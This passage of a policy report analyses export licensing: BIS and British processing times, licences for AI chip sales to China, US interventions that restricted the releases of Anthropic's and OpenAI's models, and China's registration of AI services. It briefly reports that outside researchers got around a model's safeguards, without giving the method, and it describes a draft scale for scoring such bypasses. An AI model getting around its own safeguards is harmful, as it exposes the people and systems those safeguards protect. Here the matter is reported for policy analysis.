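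The last possible cause of delay is the approval stage itself. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, whereas previous Under Secretaries rarely dealt with individual applications. BIS processes about 120 applications per working day, so spending three minutes on each would take him six hours a day. He reportedly has software that speeds up the checks, and he presumably lets most cases through unread. Still, by Little's law, if every application waited a week for his approval, almost 600 would be waiting at any time.

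The person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Outsiders cannot check this, because BIS does not publish how long applications spend at each stage. The long waits for an officer that firms described to CSIS suggest a staff shortage, but the reported holds at final approval do not.

### British licensing figures

Britain is a useful comparison because it publishes more about how long its exporters wait. Its Export Control Joint Unit issues standard individual export licences, the British counterpart of BIS's individual licenses. The unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) records 10,921 decisions on these licences in 2025, about a third of the American volume. Of the British decisions, 95% were approvals and 5% were refusals.

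The unit aims to finish 70% of applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60 working days (about 12 weeks, close to the American limit of 90 calendar days). It missed both targets in 2025. It is replacing its computer system and publishes separate results for the old and new systems because they measure processing time differently.

| Applications closed | Target | Old system, 2025 | New system, 2025 | New system, January to March 2026 |
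|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 working days | 70% | 51% | 53% | 66% |
| Within 60 working days | 99% | 72% | 91% | 92% |

In early 2026 the median British processing time was 16 days on the new system, which now handles most cases, and 18 on the old one. These figures are not directly comparable with BIS's 62 days, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take and the British figures include applications that exporters withdrew and some that turned out not to need a licence.

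Britain has also been deciding fewer cases, issuing 10,416 of these licences in 2025 compared with an average of 12,405 a year from 2008 to 2024. The unit attributes its missed targets to more complex casework, especially for dual-use goods, to the expansion of sanctions, and to running two computer systems at once. The first two pressures also apply in Washington and may explain part of the American slowdown that began before 2025.

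British statistics also cover only closed applications, so they leave out a case that has been on hold for a year. But they do show that 9% of the cases closed on the new system in 2025 had taken more than 60 working days, and BIS publishes no equivalent figure.

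## Approving AI chip sales one by one

An American company can generally sell advanced AI chips to an ally such as Japan without an individual license. It needs one to sell them to China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. Since November 2026, it has also needed one for most buyers in five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS has changed these rules several times since early 2025, which has affected both how many applications it receives and how hard they are to review.

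### Which sales need a license

Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China without a license because the chip was weak enough to fall outside the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then restricted the H20 and equivalent chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists the restriction among the year's achievements.

A month later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule that would have extended chip licensing worldwide. The announcement left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS did not confirm that this requirement was still in force until May 31, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS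 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Its guidance also referred exporters to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, so BIS may have suspected that some had stopped applying for licenses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS did not make genuine data center operators switch off chips they already had.

Policy toward China itself had loosened by then. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing such sales case by case. The change covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still expects to refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

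The rule of November 19, 2026 tightened controls outside China. It requires licenses for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add other countries. It also covers any data center, wherever it is, that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The table shows the main requirements after that rule.

| Sale of advanced AI chips | Is a license needed? | How BIS reviews it |
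|---|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker chips, shipped from the US to a user in China, with the required certifications | Yes | Case by case |
| More powerful chips for China, or applications without the certifications | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| H200-class chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Chips for the five newly listed countries | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the exporter files reports | Depends on the buyer and use |
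| Chips for a data center that gives Chinese companies computing power above the limit | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems | Case by case |

A recommender system is software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS exempted these systems because it does not consider online retail and social media feeds a comparable threat to national security.

### Conditions on H200-class chips

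An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify the chips' performance and the buyer's screening of its own customers. It must also meet conditions that protect American buyers. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for chips as good or better. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers, measured in total processing performance.

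BIS can't check that limit by looking at one application, because sales that are each small enough can together exceed half of American shipments. Officials have to keep a running total for each product. When companies ask for more than the limit allows, officials also have to decide which qualified buyers get the remaining share, and case-by-case review does not settle how to do that.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for a military user and describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. People can copy weights without moving any equipment, so it is hard to see how an American chipmaker could verify this for the life of the chips. The chipmaker would probably rely on the buyer's word.

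BIS has handed part of the technical work to the independent laboratory that tests samples from each shipment. The laboratory confirms that the chips' processing speed, memory and connections to other chips do not exceed what the exporter declared. It must have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

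This saves BIS from testing the chips itself, and sampling keeps the work manageable even for a shipment of tens of thousands of chips. But the laboratory examines the part of the application that is easiest to verify, since it can measure a chip's speed in California before the chip ships. The riskier claims concern what the buyer does after delivery, and for those BIS promises only to "routinely confirm" relevant details by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

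### Approvals for 880,000 chips

License applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish some of them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000.

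The committee's announcement does not give the number of applications involved. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on a local news site, reports 21, citing a BIS summary in the released documents that covers December 2025 to May 2026. The count is therefore less reliable than the totals. If it is right, BIS approved an average of about 42,000 chips per application. Reviewers may have handled more than 21 applications, since the count covers approvals and the companies requested nearly four times as many chips as BIS allowed.

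The average hides a pattern in the individual approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the following:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
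| BYD | 4,000 | – |

It also lists 75,000 chips for the video company Kuaishou. Seven of these nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, though the companies range from a ride-hailing service to China's largest cloud provider. The buyers probably didn't all need the same number. In December 2025 Nvidia had applied to sell Tencent 445,000. BIS seems to have set a ceiling for each supplier's sales to each buyer. If so, its reviewers mainly had to decide whether the buyer qualified.

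A standard ceiling makes review faster and keeps one buyer from taking everything. But it also meant that the most important decision, how many chips China should get, depended largely on policy rather than on each buyer's circumstances. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) that the January rule could allow a total of up to one million chips. BIS approved almost nine-tenths of that number within about five months of the first known application.

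Wrongly approving one of these applications could equip a national AI program, a far more serious mistake than wrongly approving a shipment of aircraft parts that lets one buyer repair some aircraft. The November rule classifies computing power as "significant" once it passes the equivalent of about 800 chips, assuming the rating of 15,000 units per chip used in the Malaysian example above. One approval of 75,000 chips is more than 90 times that amount.

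The committee was concerned that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which defines military users separately, but they meant that one department approved sales to companies that another had publicly linked to the Chinese military. The committee also said that several Nvidia applications named intermediaries that press reports had connected with a risk of diversion. Those reports do not prove smuggling, and a company's name on an application does not show that BIS approved its role. Because the same few intermediaries appeared repeatedly, a thorough investigation of each could have informed several applications.

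Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The BIS tables, dated May 11, mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped". Under Secretary Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and that its licenses were subject to strict conditions and limited volumes. The records therefore show how BIS decides under the January rule, but little about whether the conditions work once chips arrive.

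### How much work the new rules add

BIS expected the January rule to bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in 2025.

The estimate is a poor guide to the work involved. US agencies have to calculate how much paperwork a rule creates for the public, and BIS put the extra burden at 28.3 hours a year for all 100 applications, or about 17 minutes each. An exporter could hardly describe a Chinese data center's security and list its remote customers in that time. The calculation also covers only the applicant's time, and the rule gives no figure for the reviewers'.

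The November rule could produce more applications, because it covers five countries and applies to existing data centers as well as new sales. But its exemption for American-owned buyers should remove many of the largest orders from review, since US cloud companies build data centers abroad. The remaining applicants will mostly be local and third-country operators, whose owners and customers BIS is less likely to know.

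Even 1,000 such applications a year would add only about 3% to BIS's total, but a data center can take more work to review than a rifle shipment. Officials have to trace the data center's owners, study how it is connected to other sites and write conditions on remote access. If this made each review take ten times as long as average, 150 data center applications would add as much work as 1,500 ordinary ones, or about 5% of the 2025 load. In the simple queue model described earlier, that could nearly double the average wait at an office already 90% busy.

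The first applications will also arrive all at once. Data centers that already provide more than the permitted computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, or "face future export restrictions". BIS has 90 days to resolve an application, not counting pauses, and took 62 days on average in 2025. An operator could apply on the first day, answer every question promptly and still miss the deadline because BIS had not decided.

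Officials will be revising the rule at the same time. BIS issued it without first asking for comments, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies can comment until January 19, four weeks before existing data centers need their licenses. Some of the people who best understand the rule may also work outside BIS. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

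### Checking the buyer

An end-use check is an inspection, before or after shipment, to verify that a buyer is genuine and uses the item as declared. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates carried out about 88%. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a license, or roughly one for every 565 applications processed. The other 1,786 checked whether goods already shipped were where they should be.

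These figures cover everything BIS licenses, so we can't tell from them how often its officers visit buyers of AI chips. A low rate is reasonable for most trade, because visiting every buyer of hunting rifles or valves would be a poor use of officers' time. But there are few large chip applications, so BIS could make visits for a much higher share of them. One visit for each of the 21 reported approvals would have taken up about two-fifths of the year's pre-license checks. Twenty more visits a year is not a large increase for an agency with inspectors around the world, though visits in China would depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

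An early visit is particularly useful for AI chips because they need a suitable building. Someone who claims to be installing 20,000 of them must have a site with enough electricity and cooling, or at least a credible plan to build one. An inspector who finds only a small rented office before delivery can stop the sale. If the inspector finds this after delivery, BIS has to find out where the chips went.

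In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. They allege that the defendants conspired to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia that posed as the customers. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers.

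If the allegations are true, the documents for each sale named a buyer that was never going to keep the equipment. An official in Washington who checked those documents against a list of banned companies would have found nothing wrong, because the scheme used companies that were not on the list. The alleged role of a senior executive is a further problem, because export controls rely on the seller to know its customers and report truthfully, and most of the January rule's conditions are statements by the exporter. An inspector might discover that a customer has misled an honest manufacturer, but the manufacturer's records are much less reliable if its own managers are helping to deceive the government.

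BIS may never have reviewed the transactions in this case, because many sales of AI chips to Southeast Asia needed no license at the time. The case therefore does not show that licensing officers approved a false application. The November rule closes part of that gap by requiring licenses for four Southeast Asian countries. Reviewers will now see who claims to be buying, and a false statement on an application gives prosecutors another possible charge. But a front company can also apply for a license, and to recognize one, officials need to know who owns it, how it is paying and whether it has space for the servers.

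BIS's enforcement agents co-led the investigation that uncovered the alleged scheme, and the defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The threat of prosecution may deter other executives, but it does not bring back chips already in China.

### Why remote access is harder to license

When a company in Shanghai rents time on a cluster in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia, so controls on shipments to China do not apply to them. BIS wrote in its November announcement that cloud computing had made this kind of access increasingly possible.

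Export licensing suits shipments because each one happens once. The exporter names a buyer, officials review the sale, and customs can inspect the crate at the border. Remote access to chips is a service that continues for years, and its customers can change from day to day. When the chips leave the United States, the data center may not have signed up any customers. Officials can review its business plan, but that is only a prediction of who the customers will be.

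The November rule tries to address this by covering chips after export. If a data center starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than permitted, its owner or operator has to apply for a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster points out that operators also cannot avoid the rule by building a small share of American chips into foreign equipment, as some other export rules allow.

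This moves much of the responsibility to foreign companies that may never have dealt with BIS. A Thai operator has to work out whether each large customer has a parent company in China, add up what all such customers use, and apply before the total passes the limit. If it does not apply, BIS has no routine way of noticing, because no chips cross a border for customs officers to see when a customer in Bangkok increases its cloud subscription from 700 chips to 900.

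Applying the limit requires technical judgment, because linked data centers count together if their network lets them share resources and balance work as a unit. Morrison Foerster recommends that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That may be lawful, but a licensing officer then has to understand the network design to know whether the rule applies.

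A customer could also avoid the license requirement by renting from several operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators, none of which has other Chinese customers. Under the rule as Morrison Foerster describes it, nobody would need a license, because each operator stays below the limit of about 800 chips, even though the customer has 2,100. This arrangement is less useful for training one model, which is slower and more awkward across separate clouds than on one cluster, than for running many copies of a finished model, which are much easier to divide among operators.

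BIS would also have to check the exemption for recommender systems, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator may be able to tell the two apart from patterns of use, but many cloud customers expect privacy, and a customer could describe its work inaccurately. BIS would need either detailed usage records or confidence in the operator's own monitoring.

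Remote access has an advantage for regulators because it can be cut off. An operator can close a customer's account within minutes, but BIS cannot recall a chip from a warehouse in Shenzhen. The hardware also stays in a country where American inspectors are more likely to get in. If licenses required operators to keep usage records, report new Chinese customers and suspend accounts on request, BIS might have more control over rented chips than over exported ones. It would then have to supervise cloud companies continuously, which is a different job from deciding applications and would grow with every license it granted.

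### Chip licensing on the four tests

Chip licensing involves few enough decisions to pass the first test, most clearly for China. Few companies make the chips, few buyers can afford tens of thousands of them, and even twice the 100 extra applications BIS estimated would not change its total much. The five new countries and their data centers make the number less certain, but it should still be small compared with the trade in firearms and aircraft parts.

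BIS has not shown that it can decide applications quickly enough, which is the second test. A standard ceiling like the apparent 75,000 chips shortens a review by settling the hardest question in advance. BIS has no similar shortcut for remote access yet, and the February deadline leaves it little time to develop one. Long reviews may matter less here than for other goods if the purpose is to slow China's progress, but the November rule also delays legitimate buyers in countries where Washington wants American technology to be used.

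BIS already employs officials who understand chips and foreign buyers, so it is better placed than an agency that would have to test frontier models. The shortage of qualified staff is more serious in inspection and investigation. Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened at the July hearing, according to Legis1, and Miller & Chevalier report that BIS has asked for money to more than double the enforcement team and add specialized engineers. Neither inspectors nor licensing officers have much experience auditing how a cloud company's customers use its computers.

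Chip licensing does not pass the fourth test, the quality of decisions, on the present evidence. The approvals were large, and the most important claims in them concern conduct that reviewers in Washington cannot observe. For direct sales, BIS could check more of those claims at modest cost because there are so few buyers to visit. For rented computing power, reviewing an application would not be enough, and BIS would have to keep checking after it granted the license.

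## Approving AI models one by one: the United States and China

In June and July 2026 the US government decided when the public could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress had not passed a law setting up such reviews, and the executive order that President Trump signed a week before the first model's release described a voluntary scheme.

### The June 2 executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to work with AI developers on a framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified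 test of their hacking abilities.

The model goes to trusted partners after the 30 days, and to the public later. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait well over a month between finishing a model and launching it.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days, according to CSIS's early-June analysis, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. CSIS expected the order to change little, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

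Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. Those powers include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

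On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for specific transactions, without issuing a public rule. The letter covered access to either model by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States.

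Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a product that had reached "hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic could not feasibly apply for licenses for all its foreign users, so the license requirement worked as a ban.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do everything the researchers had demonstrated. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration's position was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns.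 Outsiders can't easily judge how dangerous the weakness was, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the government did not explain its reasoning in the letter.

US officials had already seen the model. Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total. Three days after release, one outside report outweighed all that testing. A regulator that approves models before launch will also need staff to deal with what users discover afterward.

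Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he allowed access to Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

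Lutnick's first letter removed the license requirement for named organizations and his second removed it for everyone, but neither granted a license. The government had used export law to stop a release and negotiate changes, with almost no ordinary review of license applications.

The main technical change was a new filter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had led to the shutdown.

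### The limited release of GPT-5.6

With OpenAI, the government intervened before the launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

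OpenAI started the limited preview on June 26. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information, quoted in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also reported that customers needed the government's clearance.

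A company can send officials a list of its customers without creating much work, but approving each customer takes officials' time. The partners numbered roughly 20, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026), an e-commerce site's short summary of Axios's reporting. Officials can vet 20 organizations in a week or two, but they could not do the same for every business that wants to use a popular model.

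The government had cleared a general launch by July 7, when a source confirmed the decision to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released the models on July 9. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI had accepted the delay as a short-term step but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems.

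### What the two reviews required

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it restricted access | Is-informed letter | Request to the company |
| Who tested for the government | CAISI | CAISI, according to press reports |
| Published standard for approval | None | None |
| Time from restricted access to clearance | 18 days | 11 days |

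Both reviews were faster than BIS's 2025 average of 62 days for an export license, partly because the government skipped steps. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review. He explained that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping interagency review saved weeks, but it also meant that no other department had a formal chance to point out a mistake before Anthropic shut off its customers.

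When committee members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing the models was CAISI's job. So BIS could legally restrict the models but depended on others to judge how dangerous they were.

CAISI may not have been in a good position to help at first. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not communicate with other agencies. If that was still true on June 12, it is unclear who assessed the risk before the letter went out. By the end of the month, CAISI was testing Anthropic's new safeguards.

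The reviewers also had no agreed measure of how serious a safeguard failure was. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

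By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. The companies writing this scale would also be subject to it, so a regulator would need enough expertise to challenge their scores.

The process also moved quickly because very senior people were involved. Two cabinet secretaries negotiated with OpenAI, and Lutnick signed the Anthropic letters himself. Anthropic said it had also dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, CAISI and the national security agencies over the previous ten weeks.

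That would be hard to repeat for every model. Belfield's estimate implied at most 20 frontier training runs a year. If each run led to one release and each release took 18 days to clear, the reviews would add up to 360 days, so about one model would be under review at any time, on average. Separate reviews of updated versions would raise that number. Reviews would also overlap, as they did in late June, when the government dealt with both companies at once. The 18 days measure only elapsed time and don't include how many hours officials spent or how much work the companies did for them.

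Even short delays are expensive for developers. Ball argued that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. If that period is six months, an 18-day delay takes up about a tenth of it.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. A White House official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the executive order, the cyber test and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself.

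A few companies know more about the framework than the public does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials went through the framework with a larger group on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among those at the meeting. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

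As well as being unfair to small developers, this could make more work for reviewers. A company that has not seen the requirements cannot tell whether its model is covered or what evidence to prepare. Officials would have to explain the process to each newcomer and then wait for missing information, much as BIS does when an exporter sends in an incomplete application.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered. The secrecy makes it very hard to judge how the framework has worked for the models released since August. A launch without visible delay might mean that officials reviewed the model quickly, that the model fell below the classified threshold, or that the developer did not take part.

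In an earlier case, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which suggests that the voluntary approach can work without a public dispute. But Google announced this before the framework was finished, and early access alone does not show how thoroughly anyone tested the model.

BIS's export figures have many gaps, but they do include the number of applications and an average processing time. There are no public figures on how many models developers have submitted under the framework, how long the reviews took or how often officials asked for changes, so nobody outside the process can tell whether the reviewers are keeping up.

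The White House has since put more emphasis on what companies do themselves. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a safety accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

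### Is this licensing?

The administration says its framework is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also said in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order stops short of formal licensing. It warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Kessler gave developers a strong reason to take part in the order's process. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. Lutnick also used language close to a licensing official's. In his post about the end of the controls, reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that the government had worked with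 Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Critics with different politics have concluded that the scheme amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. Its main worry is that an administration that can secretly decide who gets a model, and when, could abuse that power to favor its friends or punish a company it dislikes. The think tank still accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and it wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

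Ball, who had served in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, had called the order a disguised licensing system when Trump signed it. In his essay he argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard.

That prediction was too pessimistic. Officials cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, without publishing a standard. Ball's objection still stands, because the next developer cannot know why officials approved these models. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks PYMNTS quoted from Politico. He blamed a lack of preparation and a failure to hire experts.

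Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but would not let it approve or block them, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a developer could release a model under this plan if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, companies would then release unexamined models instead of having to wait, as they do when a licensing office is understaffed.

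"Licensing" seems to fairly describe what happened in June and July. Anthropic was under a formal license requirement. OpenAI was not, but two weeks after seeing its main competitor lose access to its customers, it held back a finished product until officials agreed to the launch. The word may also fit the framework in place since August, but that depends on what happens when a developer declines a review, and no such case is public.

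The legal basis for the Anthropic letter is weak enough that the government may not be able to rely on it again. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about sales that might help foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the court may never decide the question because the directive was withdrawn. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute.

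### China's registration system

China has reviewed generative AI services one by one since August 2023, when its interim rules on them took effect. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration has turned into licensing and that the government now has a veto over the AI products its citizens can use.

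The company does most of the testing, either itself or through a contractor. A technical standard from February 2024 required it to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, the first group of which concerns political content. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and it could refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The company submits its results along with information about its training data and its list of blocked keywords.

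The regulator's provincial office reviews the application before passing it to Beijing. Officials also test the models by asking them questions, according to a July 2024 report in the Financial Times. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not processing times or rejection rates.

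By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. In 2024, the regulator accepted almost one service every working day. If the average review took four months, Little's law implies that about 80 of the applications that eventually succeeded were open at any time.

These numbers show that a government can approve hundreds of AI services a year if companies do the testing, the pass marks are public and local offices share the work. They are poor evidence that it can review frontier models in depth. Most of the registered services cannot have been frontier models, because few companies can build one. The tests mainly cover what a chatbot will say, and a company can run 1,000 questions in an afternoon. Specialists need much longer to find out whether a model can break into a bank's computers, and no fixed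 list of questions can settle it, because an attacker will try things that are not on the list.

In China, a product that simply uses a registered model through a programming interface needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Local offices registered 105 products this way in 2024, so reviewers in Beijing did not have to examine the same model again each time another company built something on it. This arrangement would save work in any country.

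## How many reviewers per-model approval would need

The number of reviewers a licensing agency needs for AI models depends mostly on what counts as a new case. A regulator that fully reviewed every new version would need many times more staff than one that reviewed each model once.

### Counting releases

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon, the newest of the four, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The table gives a minimum count for the three companies, and the true numbers are probably higher.

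| Developer | Frontier releases in 2026 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one underlying model); Fable 5.2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5; GPT-5.6; GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.5 Flash Cyber; four models in the seven weeks to November 18 | 5 |

Belfield's maximum of 20 a year may still be about right for training runs, but it looks too low for releases, since a developer can make several products from one run. Google released four models in seven weeks, a rate of about 30 a year, and five developers releasing at that rate would produce about 150. A burst of launches is a poor guide to a whole year, so 50 releases a year, or ten per developer, is a reasonable middle figure.

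Foreign models add to the work. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published with open weights in June, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3. A US license requirement could not have stopped either company from publishing its weights, but officials still wanted to know what the models could do.

### What one approval covers

The number of cases rises quickly if each approval covers less. The figures below are illustrative.

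| What needs approval | Approvals a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each frontier training run | 20 | Belfield's upper estimate |
| Each new model | 50 | Ten from each of five developers |
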